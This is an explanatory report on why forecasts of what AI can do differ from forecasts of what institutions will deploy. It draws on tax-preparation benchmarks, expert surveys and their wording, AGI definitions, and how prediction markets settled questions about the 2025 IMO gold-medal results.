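# Forecasting what AI can do and forecasting what institutions will deploy

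## Capability, release, deployment and adoption

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) can concern what a system is able to do, or what people and institutions will do with it. "Will any AI system be able to prepare an ordinary tax return without a mistake by the end of 2027?" is a *capability question*, because the answer depends only on what the technology can do. "Will AI prepare most American tax returns by the end of 2027?" is an *adoption question*, because the answer also depends on accountants, their clients, software companies and the tax authority. Researchers, economists, investors and governments make both kinds of forecast and often present them together, but the date when AI can do a task and the date when it is widely used for that task can be many years apart.

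In this report, *capability* is what an AI system can do at a stated quality, reliability and cost, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Release* happens when a developer lets people outside the company use a system. *Deployment* is an institution's decision to use a system for real tasks. *Adoption* is the share of possible users or institutions that have deployed a system, or the share of the work the system does. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through the people and organizations that could use it. The *deployment lag* is the time from when a capability first exists to when it reaches a stated level of use.

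### One tax return, four events

*TaxCalcBench* (2025) reported that the best language models of mid-2025 correctly computed fewer than a third of the federal returns in 51 simple American test cases, even when given every necessary fact. In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tried newer models on the same cases in *Law And Order*. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of the returns entirely right when it worked from the official instructions alone, and 66% when it could also search the web. The researchers then had GPT-6 write code for each line of the tax forms, ran the code on a separate set of practice returns, and made the model rewrite any line that came out wrong. The finished program got all the test returns right.

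So the same model scored 38%, 66% or 100% depending on how people set it to work, and "GPT-6 can compute a tax return" means little until someone names the set-up. (Even the 100% has an edge to it. The test cases exercised only about 73% of the branches in the tax rules, so mistakes could remain in the rarer ones.)

Whether an AI can do a task also depends on the standard for success. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from a Columbia University group, imitates clients who forget to mention things by withholding some facts until the AI asks a simulated taxpayer for them. The best score was 81.8% for getting the bottom line of the return right, but 64.0% for getting every checked field right. Developers choose what to train, outsiders discover what a model can do with better tools, and test writers choose what counts as doing the task, so nobody exactly decides that a capability exists.

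Developers decide what to release, sometimes together with a partner, and the public may get something narrower than the underlying model is capable of. Intuit's *How do I access TurboTax tools in ChatGPT?*, a help page for users of its tax software, lists a refund estimate, a personal checklist of documents, a way to upload them, and access to a human expert who can prepare the whole return.

Institutions decide whether to deploy an AI system. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, which OpenAI and the holding company Thrive Holdings built for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. In a pilot during the 2026 tax season, it processed 7,000 returns. An accountant uploads the client's papers, Tax AI drafts the return, and the accountant corrects the draft and approves the filing. The engineers, who work for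 OpenAI and Thrive, report that the system saves about a third of preparation time. They also report that at launch only a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields right, but six weeks later 86% did. Crete's firms started using the system long before it could do the job alone, because an accountant reviewed every draft. It probably also helped that Thrive owns and operates businesses like Crete, so no outside vendor had to persuade the firms to use it.

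Adoption is the sum of thousands of separate choices, and its size depends heavily on what one counts. American tax professionals had e-filed 73.9 million individual returns by April 24, 2026, according to the IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026). Crete's pilot comes to about one return for every 10,500 of those, which is a lower bound on AI use because other firms used other tools. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), which draws on more than 1,500 professionals in over two dozen countries, found that 34% of respondents at tax firms said their organization already uses generative AI. A firm that only looks up tax rules with a chatbot would count. Among the tax and accounting professionals who use such tools, 69% do tax research with them and 53% prepare returns. Only 15% of respondents across all the professions surveyed said their organization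 uses "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

Clients also influence AI adoption. Forty percent of the professionals said clients had given them conflicting instructions, some to use AI on their work and others not to.

The events also do not always happen in order. Crete's accountants were using Tax AI months before Han and colleagues published their perfect score, and those researchers built their system on models that developers had already released. Measuring deployment lag from a model's release date can therefore overstate it, if the ability appeared only when someone later worked out how to use the model.

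### RAND's three stages

RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, draws a similar division for a much larger target. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that can do most of the work people are paid for, in many different fields, at least as well as humans do it. They distinguish three stages:

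- **Capability existence:** a system with the given capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** widely used products or workflows include the capability, but broad effects on society have yet to appear.
- **Onset of societal transformation:** AI begins to affect productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and on a significant scale.

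The framework has no separate stage for release, though the RAND researchers note that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints could keep an AGI-level system from being widely available for some time. The last stage also requires more than adoption, since most accounting firms could deploy an AI tax system without any detectable effect on national productivity figures.

According to Sarma and colleagues, computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast when it will transform the economy. Their example is a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labor impact until 2045. Both may be right, in which case the lag between the two events is about 15 years. Averaging the two dates would give roughly 2037, a year for which neither has predicted anything in particular. To find out whether they disagree,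 one has to ask each of them the other's question. Perhaps the economist also expects AGI by 2030. Or perhaps the researcher thinks AGI would reshape the labor market within three years, in which case they disagree about the lag.

How long AI adoption will lag behind capability is still disputed. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took decades to raise productivity in American factories, but they warn against assuming a similar gap for AI, since software spreads over the internet almost at once and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Clarifying definitions does not make everyone agree, either. People in the same organizations, with similar training and the same data, still reach very different conclusions about dates and risks.

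### Two opposite errors

The fact that AI had drafted very few of the country's tax returns by April 2026 did not show that it was unable to draft them. Institutions leave working technology unused for many reasons, including cost, law, habit, fear of blame, and *algorithm aversion*, which means choosing a human's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is known to perform better.

Sometimes people don't use a released capability for a minor reason. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their first release. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. A forecaster who took the earlier usage figures as evidence that the models weren't useful would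 have overlooked the effect of making users select them from a menu.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly. Some readers came to agree with them after being disappointed by GPT-5, but Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood the forecast. In their view, it holds even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to it.

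The opposite error is to infer use from ability, for example by concluding that accountants will soon have little to do because a program computes every test return correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between ability and use. Someone has to turn a capability into a product, users have to learn it, and organizations and sometimes laws have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor regard capability thresholds as necessary for impact but not always sufficient. Their example of failure at the last step is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

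Even people inside institutions misjudge how quickly AI will become central to their work. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's previous survey, 29% of professionals expected generative AI to become central to their work within a year. A year later, the share who said it was central had risen by only three percentage points, although the share whose organizations used generative AI at all had risen from 22% to 40%.

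Economists' measures of *exposure* can also be mistaken for forecasts of adoption. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Tax preparation may be highly exposed, but that alone isn't enough to predict when tax preparers will adopt AI.

Skill at forecasting what AI can do may not carry over to forecasting what institutions will deploy. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but find that its predictions about social impacts mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and they say he conceded this. He is only one forecaster, judged by people who disagree with him about a great deal, but this result is what one would expect if the two subjects require different knowledge.

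### Which decisions need which forecast

A single malicious user with a system that can find and exploit software flaws could do serious damage before such systems are widely deployed. But one accounting firm that uses AI to halve its staff barely changes national statistics, and unemployment among accountants would rise only if many firms did the same. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do. They recommend that labor and education policy follow observed economic change, since there is more time to watch and adjust in those areas.

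Confusing forecasts of what AI can do with forecasts of what institutions will deploy leads to badly timed policy. A government that waits for wide use before preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks will be late. If it overhauls job training after every impressive test result, it may spend heavily on a shift that takes twenty years to arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so policy should focus on deployment and worry less about the speed of development. Part of their disagreement with RAND is over the word "deploy", since a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's network has also deployed it, in a sense. The rest is about warning time. Anyone who thinks that a few users, or the developer's own staff, could do great harm with a new capability needs to know early that it exists, and adoption statistics will not provide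 that warning.

### How forecasters pose and settle questions

Much of the public forecasting on AI takes place on forecasting platforms and prediction markets. A forecasting platform collects probabilities from its users and combines them. Metaculus, one of the best known, uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. In a prediction market, participants trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays one dollar sells for 30 cents, the price implies that the event has about a 30% chance of happening.

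Both kinds of forecast depend on *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide how a question is settled. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. Its administrators follow the text wherever they can, even if the question's author meant something different. They resolve a question as "ambiguous" when the facts remain too unclear to decide it, and annul it when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. Nobody receives a score in either case.

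A capability question about tax returns is fairly easy to write, such as "Will any AI system get at least 95% of the TaxCalcBench returns entirely right before a given date?" Han and colleagues' system has already done this. An adoption question, such as "Will AI draft at least a tenth of professionally filed returns in 2028?", is harder to resolve because IRS statistics separate professional from self-prepared returns but don't record AI use. The answer would have to come from a survey, in which "using AI" could mean different things.

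Sarma and colleagues observe that a question about "reaching AGI" cannot be cleanly resolved, so forecasting platforms substitute something narrower and more concrete. Because narrower targets are easier to meet, they think the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those from expert surveys with broader definitions.

A *conditional forecast* can link a question about what AI can do to one about what institutions will deploy, while keeping the two distinct. It gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. For example, if an AI system passes a demanding tax test by the end of 2027, how likely is it that a third of accounting firms will let AI draft returns by 2030? Metaculus runs such questions in pairs, one for if the condition is met and one for if it is not, and annuls the question whose assumption proves false.

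## How surveys tell respondents to set adoption aside

The simplest way to keep adoption out of a forecast is to tell people to ignore it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave that instruction to 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The answers, collected in October 2023, are too old to use as forecasts, since the researchers' best-known estimate had already moved by 13 years since the previous survey, about fourteen months earlier. The survey is still useful as a test of wording. Grace and colleagues asked two groups nearly the same question in different forms and told both to ignore adoption, yet the groups' answers were 69 years apart.

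### "Think feasibility, not adoption"

One part of the survey covers 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment processing website. Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The instructions continued: "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to."

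This rule excludes adoption from the forecast, along with release and even the developer's decision to try. If no major lab cares about laundry, that doesn't delay the date when laundry-folding becomes feasible. The drawback is that the forecasts are harder to check. A lab's success shows that a task is feasible, but if no lab has tried, outsiders have to guess what would have happened if one had.

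Two broader questions concern human work as a whole. Some respondents forecast *high-level machine intelligence*, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast *full automation of labor*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues told both groups, "Think feasibility, not adoption," and asked them to leave out anything for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Price still matters under both definitions, so a machine that could do every job, but only at ten times the wage, would not count.

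Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave the probability of reaching it by three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year when the average reached 50%.

### A 69-year gap between tasks and jobs

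The 1,714 researchers who answered the question about tasks gave a 50% date of 2047. The 774 who answered the question about occupations gave 2116. A gap of this kind had also appeared in both earlier rounds of the survey:

| Survey year | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

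This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do, so the date for occupations should be about the same or earlier. Respondents were randomly assigned a question, so the two groups shouldn't differ much in outlook. The gap is smaller at the early end of the curves, where the 10% dates are 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

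Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Some of it may arise because such answers often depend on how a question is asked. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave dates for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, though the two forms mean the same thing. This 17-year difference is large, but it is only a quarter of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations.

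The two questions also had different preambles. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the people forecasting occupations could allow for a war or a collapse in research. This difference could explain most of the gap only if many of them expected a disruption serious enough to delay progress by decades.

Before giving a date for all occupations, the occupation group also forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last that machines could replace. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

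In a January 2024 preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had offered two further possibilities, based on their experience of testing the questions. They had tested them by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant (Grace 2025, *FAQ*). People may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some respondents may also have taken full automation of labor to require that employers adopt the machines, "contrary to the question wording".

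The idea about physical work fits poorly with the occupations that respondents named as the last to become automatable. Computer and mathematical jobs drew the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). If respondents had been thinking mainly of dexterity, one would expect more of them to have named manual trades such as plumbing. But they were AI researchers, who may just be especially aware of how hard their own work is.

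The adoption explanation is more plausible. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, unions, licensing boards and workers who don't want to be replaced, while a "task" is just something a machine can or can't do. One sentence of instruction may not be enough to make respondents set adoption aside. But the only evidence for this is an impression from test interviews. Nobody counted how many respondents considered adoption anyway, or worked out how far this moved the date. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues leave out both the physical-work and the adoption explanations without giving a reason, and say only that other differences between the questions may have mattered.

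A future survey could easily test this by asking the same respondents for two dates, one for when machines could do every occupation and one for when machines will actually be doing most of that work. Respondents who can give their views about adoption separately have less reason to let those views affect their answer about feasibility. If the feasibility date then moved much earlier, misreading was probably a large part of the gap.

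### RAND's mistaken description

Sarma and colleagues carefully separate capability from deployment in their three-stage framework, but they blur the two when they summarize this survey. They write that its estimate for full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey's definition does not require deployment. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defined full automation by what "machines could be built" to do and explicitly told respondents not to think about adoption.

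The mistake matters because it explains away the puzzle. A reader who takes 2047 as a date for capability and 2116 as a date for deployment will conclude that AI researchers expect deployment to lag capability by 69 years. No respondent gave an estimate of that lag. RAND's description might happen to match what some respondents had in mind, if they misread the question as Grace and colleagues suspected. But then 2116 would mix two kinds of answer in unknown proportions, making it no better as a forecast of deployment than as a forecast of capability.

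Elsewhere in their report, Sarma and colleagues discuss the 69-year gap but give the wrong wording for high-level machine intelligence. They describe it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. That is far easier to achieve than the definition respondents saw, which requires doing every task better and more cheaply than people. A gap of several decades looks quite reasonable under the easier definition, since "most professions" could come long before "all occupations", but not under the one respondents saw.

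Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their text and that each coauthor reviewed every reference. They list conflating distinct concepts among the recurring faults they corrected in the drafts. It is unknown whether a model or a person introduced these two errors. Both are easy to miss when checking citations, because the cited survey exists and the dates are right.

### Newer surveys and newer definitions

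Grace led another round of the survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". By May 2026 the blog of AI Impacts still had no post with them. Grace also mentions a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that had 53% more respondents than hers. She considers its methods weaker in most respects, partly because only 4% of the people invited took part, against 15% for her own 2023 survey. (She is of course comparing her own work with a rival's.)

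Other groups have collected their own forecasts using different definitions, sometimes for the same term. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines "human-level machine intelligence" as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The median answer in the previous year's exercise was 2030. This definition leaves out physical work and doesn't mention price. The respondents also differed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with some deliberate simplification, as junior AI professionals. The 17-year gap between 2030 and Grace and colleagues' median of 2047 could therefore come from an easier target, a later survey or more optimistic respondents, and how much each contributed can't be determined from the two medians alone.

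The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has the most elaborate definition. It runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include more than 300 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system would count as AGI if it met these conditions:

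- It is commercially available.
- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the year they expected that to happen, assuming it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

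The panel's definition of AGI combines a performance standard with a loose cost limit. A system could qualify while costing five times as much as the worker it outperforms, whereas Grace and colleagues counted only machines that are cheaper than people. Few employers would want such a system for ordinary work at that price, so AGI in this sense could exist for years with very little adoption.

The commercial availability requirement depends on a developer releasing the system. A developer that built such a system but kept it for its own staff would delay the panel's date without changing what AI can do. This makes the definition less suitable for anyone worried about what happens inside AI companies, but easier to check, since outsiders can test a product on sale. The definition doesn't require adoption, because nobody has to buy the system. The requirement that most panelists agree depends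 on those panelists' judgment.

These medians also assume that the event happens before 2100, so the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI is later than 2050. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, an even chance overall falls at the 62.5% point of the conditional forecast (0.5 divided by 0.8). That point is between the experts' 50% year of 2050 and their 75% year of 2065, somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because each figure is a median over many people, and no single expert need hold all of them. The superforecasters' 2047 is hardly comparable with the 2047 in the survey by Grace and colleagues, because that survey had no such condition and also covered physical work.

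In a footnote to the same post, the institute gives yet another definition, the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so anyone quoting the 2050 figure should say which definition it uses.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also forecasts a much narrower milestone that it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The definition is mainly about capability, but it expresses that capability through a hypothetical choice. The company doesn't have to fire anyone, and would presumably prefer to keep both the engineers and the AI. The cost of running the AI matters only indirectly, because a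 sensible company would consider it when choosing. A system used only inside the company would still count.

Forecasters can't observe a hypothetical choice, so they have to infer when it would change. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project inferred this from three kinds of evidence: the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives to engineers at leading AI companies, and the revenue of the leading company. It gave the speed-up the most weight. In a simple version of the calculation, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes these engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

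This evidence still depends partly on adoption. A company's speed-up depends partly on how its engineers use the tools, and its revenue depends on customers deciding to pay. A forecaster can reasonably use such figures to estimate a capability, but they could rise because sales or engineers' habits improve while the model stays the same.

The AI Futures Project also found that its own members had been forecasting different things. Some had predicted when the milestones would actually arrive, allowing for factors such as government intervention, while others had assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. They have now settled on the second approach. If a few specialists can disagree without noticing about a milestone they defined themselves, hundreds of busy researchers might have done the same with a question they saw once.

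The table compares what each definition includes:

| Milestone | Capability | Price | Release | Choice or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible task (2023 survey) | A top lab could do it within a year | Not stated | Not needed | Explicitly set aside |
| High-level machine intelligence (2023 survey) | Every task, better than workers | Cheaper than workers | Not needed | None |
| Full automation of labor (2023 survey) | Every occupation, better than workers | Cheaper than workers | Not needed | None |
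| Human-level machine intelligence (AI Futures Project) | Every cognitive task, better than humans | Not stated | Not needed | None |
| AGI (2026 panel) | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks | Up to five times human cost | Must be on sale | Most panelists must agree |
| Automated Coder | Worth more for coding than all the human engineers | Indirect | Not needed | A company's hypothetical preference |

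### Forecasting what a panel will say

The panel's forecasts of its own future opinion had already caused trouble in its first report, from November 2025. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The instructions said the scenarios concerned capabilities, "not adoption", and that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep people from using AI for everything it could do.

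Respondents had a clear instruction to set adoption aside, but they then had to estimate what percentage of panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the online forum where the institute had announced its results, noticed the problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, then distinguished three questions that the institute had treated as one. The report's main text presented the answers as the chance that progress will be rapid. A footnote described them as the chance that the panel will choose "rapid". The survey had asked for the share of panelists who will choose "rapid".

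An example adapted from titotal shows how far these can diverge. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 10% chance that the panel's most common answer will be wrong, whether or not progress is rapid. Her probability that "rapid" will be the most common answer is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 28%. Now suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. On average, she should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of panelists to choose "rapid".

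Even that answer is right only under the institute's scoring rule, which penalizes the square of each error and so rewards giving the average. If the penalty were the size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and titotal suspects that many answered one of the simpler questions. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had. If so, the 23% combines answers to different questions, and correcting the report's wording can't separate them.

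The institute corrected the sentence in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. An automatically generated summary below the post still states that experts give the scenario "a 23% chance".

The institute asked about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but it can count the panel's votes, score the forecasts and learn who predicts well. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that a stubborn expert who will call progress "rapid" no matter what happens can still make a useful prediction about what everyone else will say. He added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, and that he didn't think the criticism affected the results much. titotal accepts much of this but points out that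 a single number can't separate an expert's own view of progress from their prediction about the panel. An expert who answers 50% might think rapid progress is as likely as not, or might think the panelists will answer at random. titotal recommends asking first for the expert's own probability, even though it can't be scored, and then for a prediction about the panel.

The 2026 question about AGI avoids part of the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, not the size of the vote. But the experts' answer of 80% still combines their expectations of AI with their expectations of their fellow panelists. The Forecasting Research Institute explains this wording in the text of its post, but in the heading it writes only that most experts expect AGI before 2100.

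## How forecasting platforms settle questions about unreleased AI

Whether a definition requires release matters in practice only when a developer has built something the public can't use. This happened in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious such contest for high-school students. People had been betting on such a result for years, on several platforms and under different rules. Some rules concerned only what an AI could do, while others also required that outsiders be able to run, copy or check it.

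### Two gold medals in July 2025

The IMO has six problems, split evenly between two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42, and a gold medal in 2025 required 35. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), an essay that collects the announcements and the reactions to them, Google's and OpenAI's models each scored 35 by solving the first five problems and missing the sixth.

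OpenAI announced its International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) result first, on a Saturday. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a forum discussion, reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, who led the work. The model read the official problems, kept to the human time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or the internet. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently, and OpenAI counted a score only when all three agreed. Google DeepMind, which was cooperating with the organizers, waited until the following Monday to announce its result. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score.

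Even the official grading covered only the finished proofs. The organizers couldn't confirm how much computing power the models had used or whether people had intervened, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

Neither model was available to the public. Wei wrote that OpenAI had no plans to release anything this good at mathematics "for several months". Google promised a version first to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers to its Ultra plan.

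Forecasters had been moving their estimates earlier for years but still expected this result slightly too late. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a series of median forecasts that put the first AI gold in 2043 as of July 2021, in 2029 a year later, and in 2026 by July 2024. Just before the announcements, traders thought a 2025 gold was somewhat less likely than not.

A gold medal is also a rough measure of ability, because it depends on how hard that year's problems are. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. More than 15% of the human contestants solved the third problem, the highest share for a third problem in ten years. The same models could have missed gold on a slightly harder exam, and every question about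 the gold medal would then have had a different answer for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Five questions about one result

The best-known question grew out of a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano wrote in February 2022, set out the terms. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%.

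No money changed hands, but Christiano worked out how much credit each man should gain. A gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's (0.16 divided by 0.08), so if it happened, someone who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If it didn't, Christiano's relative weight should rise by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 divided by 0.84). Christiano later agreed with a critic that this was too much to ask of readers, since neither man had studied the matter carefully. By the same arithmetic, if the bet had required a public model, the events of July 2025 would have raised Christiano's relative weight by a factor of about 1.1 instead of doubling Yudkowsky's.

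Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* turned the disagreement into a market, in which traders bet play money. It resolves Yes if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted what it would take for him to concede:

- A credible public announcement that an AI had solved enough problems completely to win gold, with no partial credit. He would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible.
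- Four and a half hours for each day's problems. If a company kept quiet about the running time and the system seemed to need enormous computing power, he would assume it had taken too long.
- Software, computers and settings that were all in place before the contest. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, though it could split its computing power among a hundred approaches and let an automatic rule choose.

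The listed terms don't require the AI to be released. The July results appear to meet them, since five complete solutions need no partial credit and both companies said they had kept to the time limit. A commenter on Christiano's original post reported that the market was at 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The commenter thought the result didn't formally count yet but looked close to a win for Yudkowsky.

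A second Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), did have a release condition, but it only required that some people outside the developer could run the model. Outside safety testers would count, but Google's staff using an internal tool would not. The market's creator, Lovre, required outside access before the contest as a convenient way to keep information about the problems from reaching the AI, and wasn't really trying to measure release.

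Lovre resolved the market No on July 29, citing MathArena's tests of publicly accessible models on the 2025 problems, in which none came close to gold. One trader objected that a new paper reported much better results from an existing model with cleverer prompting. Lovre answered that the prompts included hints, and that people who already know the solutions can always nudge a model toward them. In the extreme case, they could paste in the solution and ask the model to repeat it. Lovre also offered every Yes bettor twice what they would have won, provided that exactly the same prompting took the same models to gold or near-gold on the 2026 problems.

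Traders had a similar argument over Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. They disagreed about whether a model released before the contest would qualify if the software guiding it came out afterwards. As with GPT-6 and the tax returns, what a model can do depends on the set-up, and here the set-up was newer than the model.

Two real-money markets had short titles but much stricter rules. On the prediction market Polymarket, 929 traders traded about $1 million on whether "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades. The rules require either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize to show that an AI has won its challenge or prize. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which had $88,019 of trading, relied on the Grand Challenge's committee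 and on XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize.

Winning either competition takes more than a gold-level score. Under the proposed rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, the AI must write its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest, and others must be able to reproduce the result easily. XTX Markets offers $5 million to the first AI that performs at gold standard in a competition XTX has approved, provided the entrants follow the company's protocol for sharing their work publicly. OpenAI and Google had kept their models private and written their proofs in English, so they met neither set of conditions. In the last trades that Struct lists, a Yes share on Polymarket cost a tenth of a cent.

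Metaculus put the open-source condition in the title of its question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which was still open three months after the two announcements.

| Question | What a Yes required | Result or recorded price |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the Yudkowsky–Christiano market | Either man acknowledges a gold by an AI built before the contest | 93% after OpenAI's announcement |
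| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Some people outside the developer could run the model | Resolved No on July 29, 2025 |
| Polymarket, as shown by Struct | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won | Yes at 0.1 cents in the last trades |
| Kalshi | The Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets verify a gold | Yes at about 30 cents in spring 2025 |
| Metaculus, a question about the date | An open-source AI wins gold | Open in October 2025; one recorded median estimate was April 2026 |

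Only the second row gives an official settlement. The prices in the other rows are weaker evidence because they show what traders expected a platform to decide, although the price of 0.1 cents indicates that Polymarket's traders were almost certain of the decision.

The differences in wording had already shown up in prices before the contest. Around the time Yes cost 30 cents on Kalshi, it stood at 69% on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which had no open-source condition. Manifold traders noticed the gap and attributed it to that condition. If they were right, the two groups may have agreed about AI's mathematical ability and differed only because they were forecasting different events. A journalist who quoted either number as "the chance that AI wins gold" would have misled readers about one of the two events.

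### Relying on a dormant competition

Polymarket and Kalshi had left the decision to the Grand Challenge, a project that was barely active. Thaman (2025) opened *gdm claims gold medal*, a discussion among Lean users, by calling Google's result very impressive but doubting that a proprietary model could qualify for the Challenge. Another participant called the Challenge "sort of dead". Its published rules were only ever a preliminary proposal.

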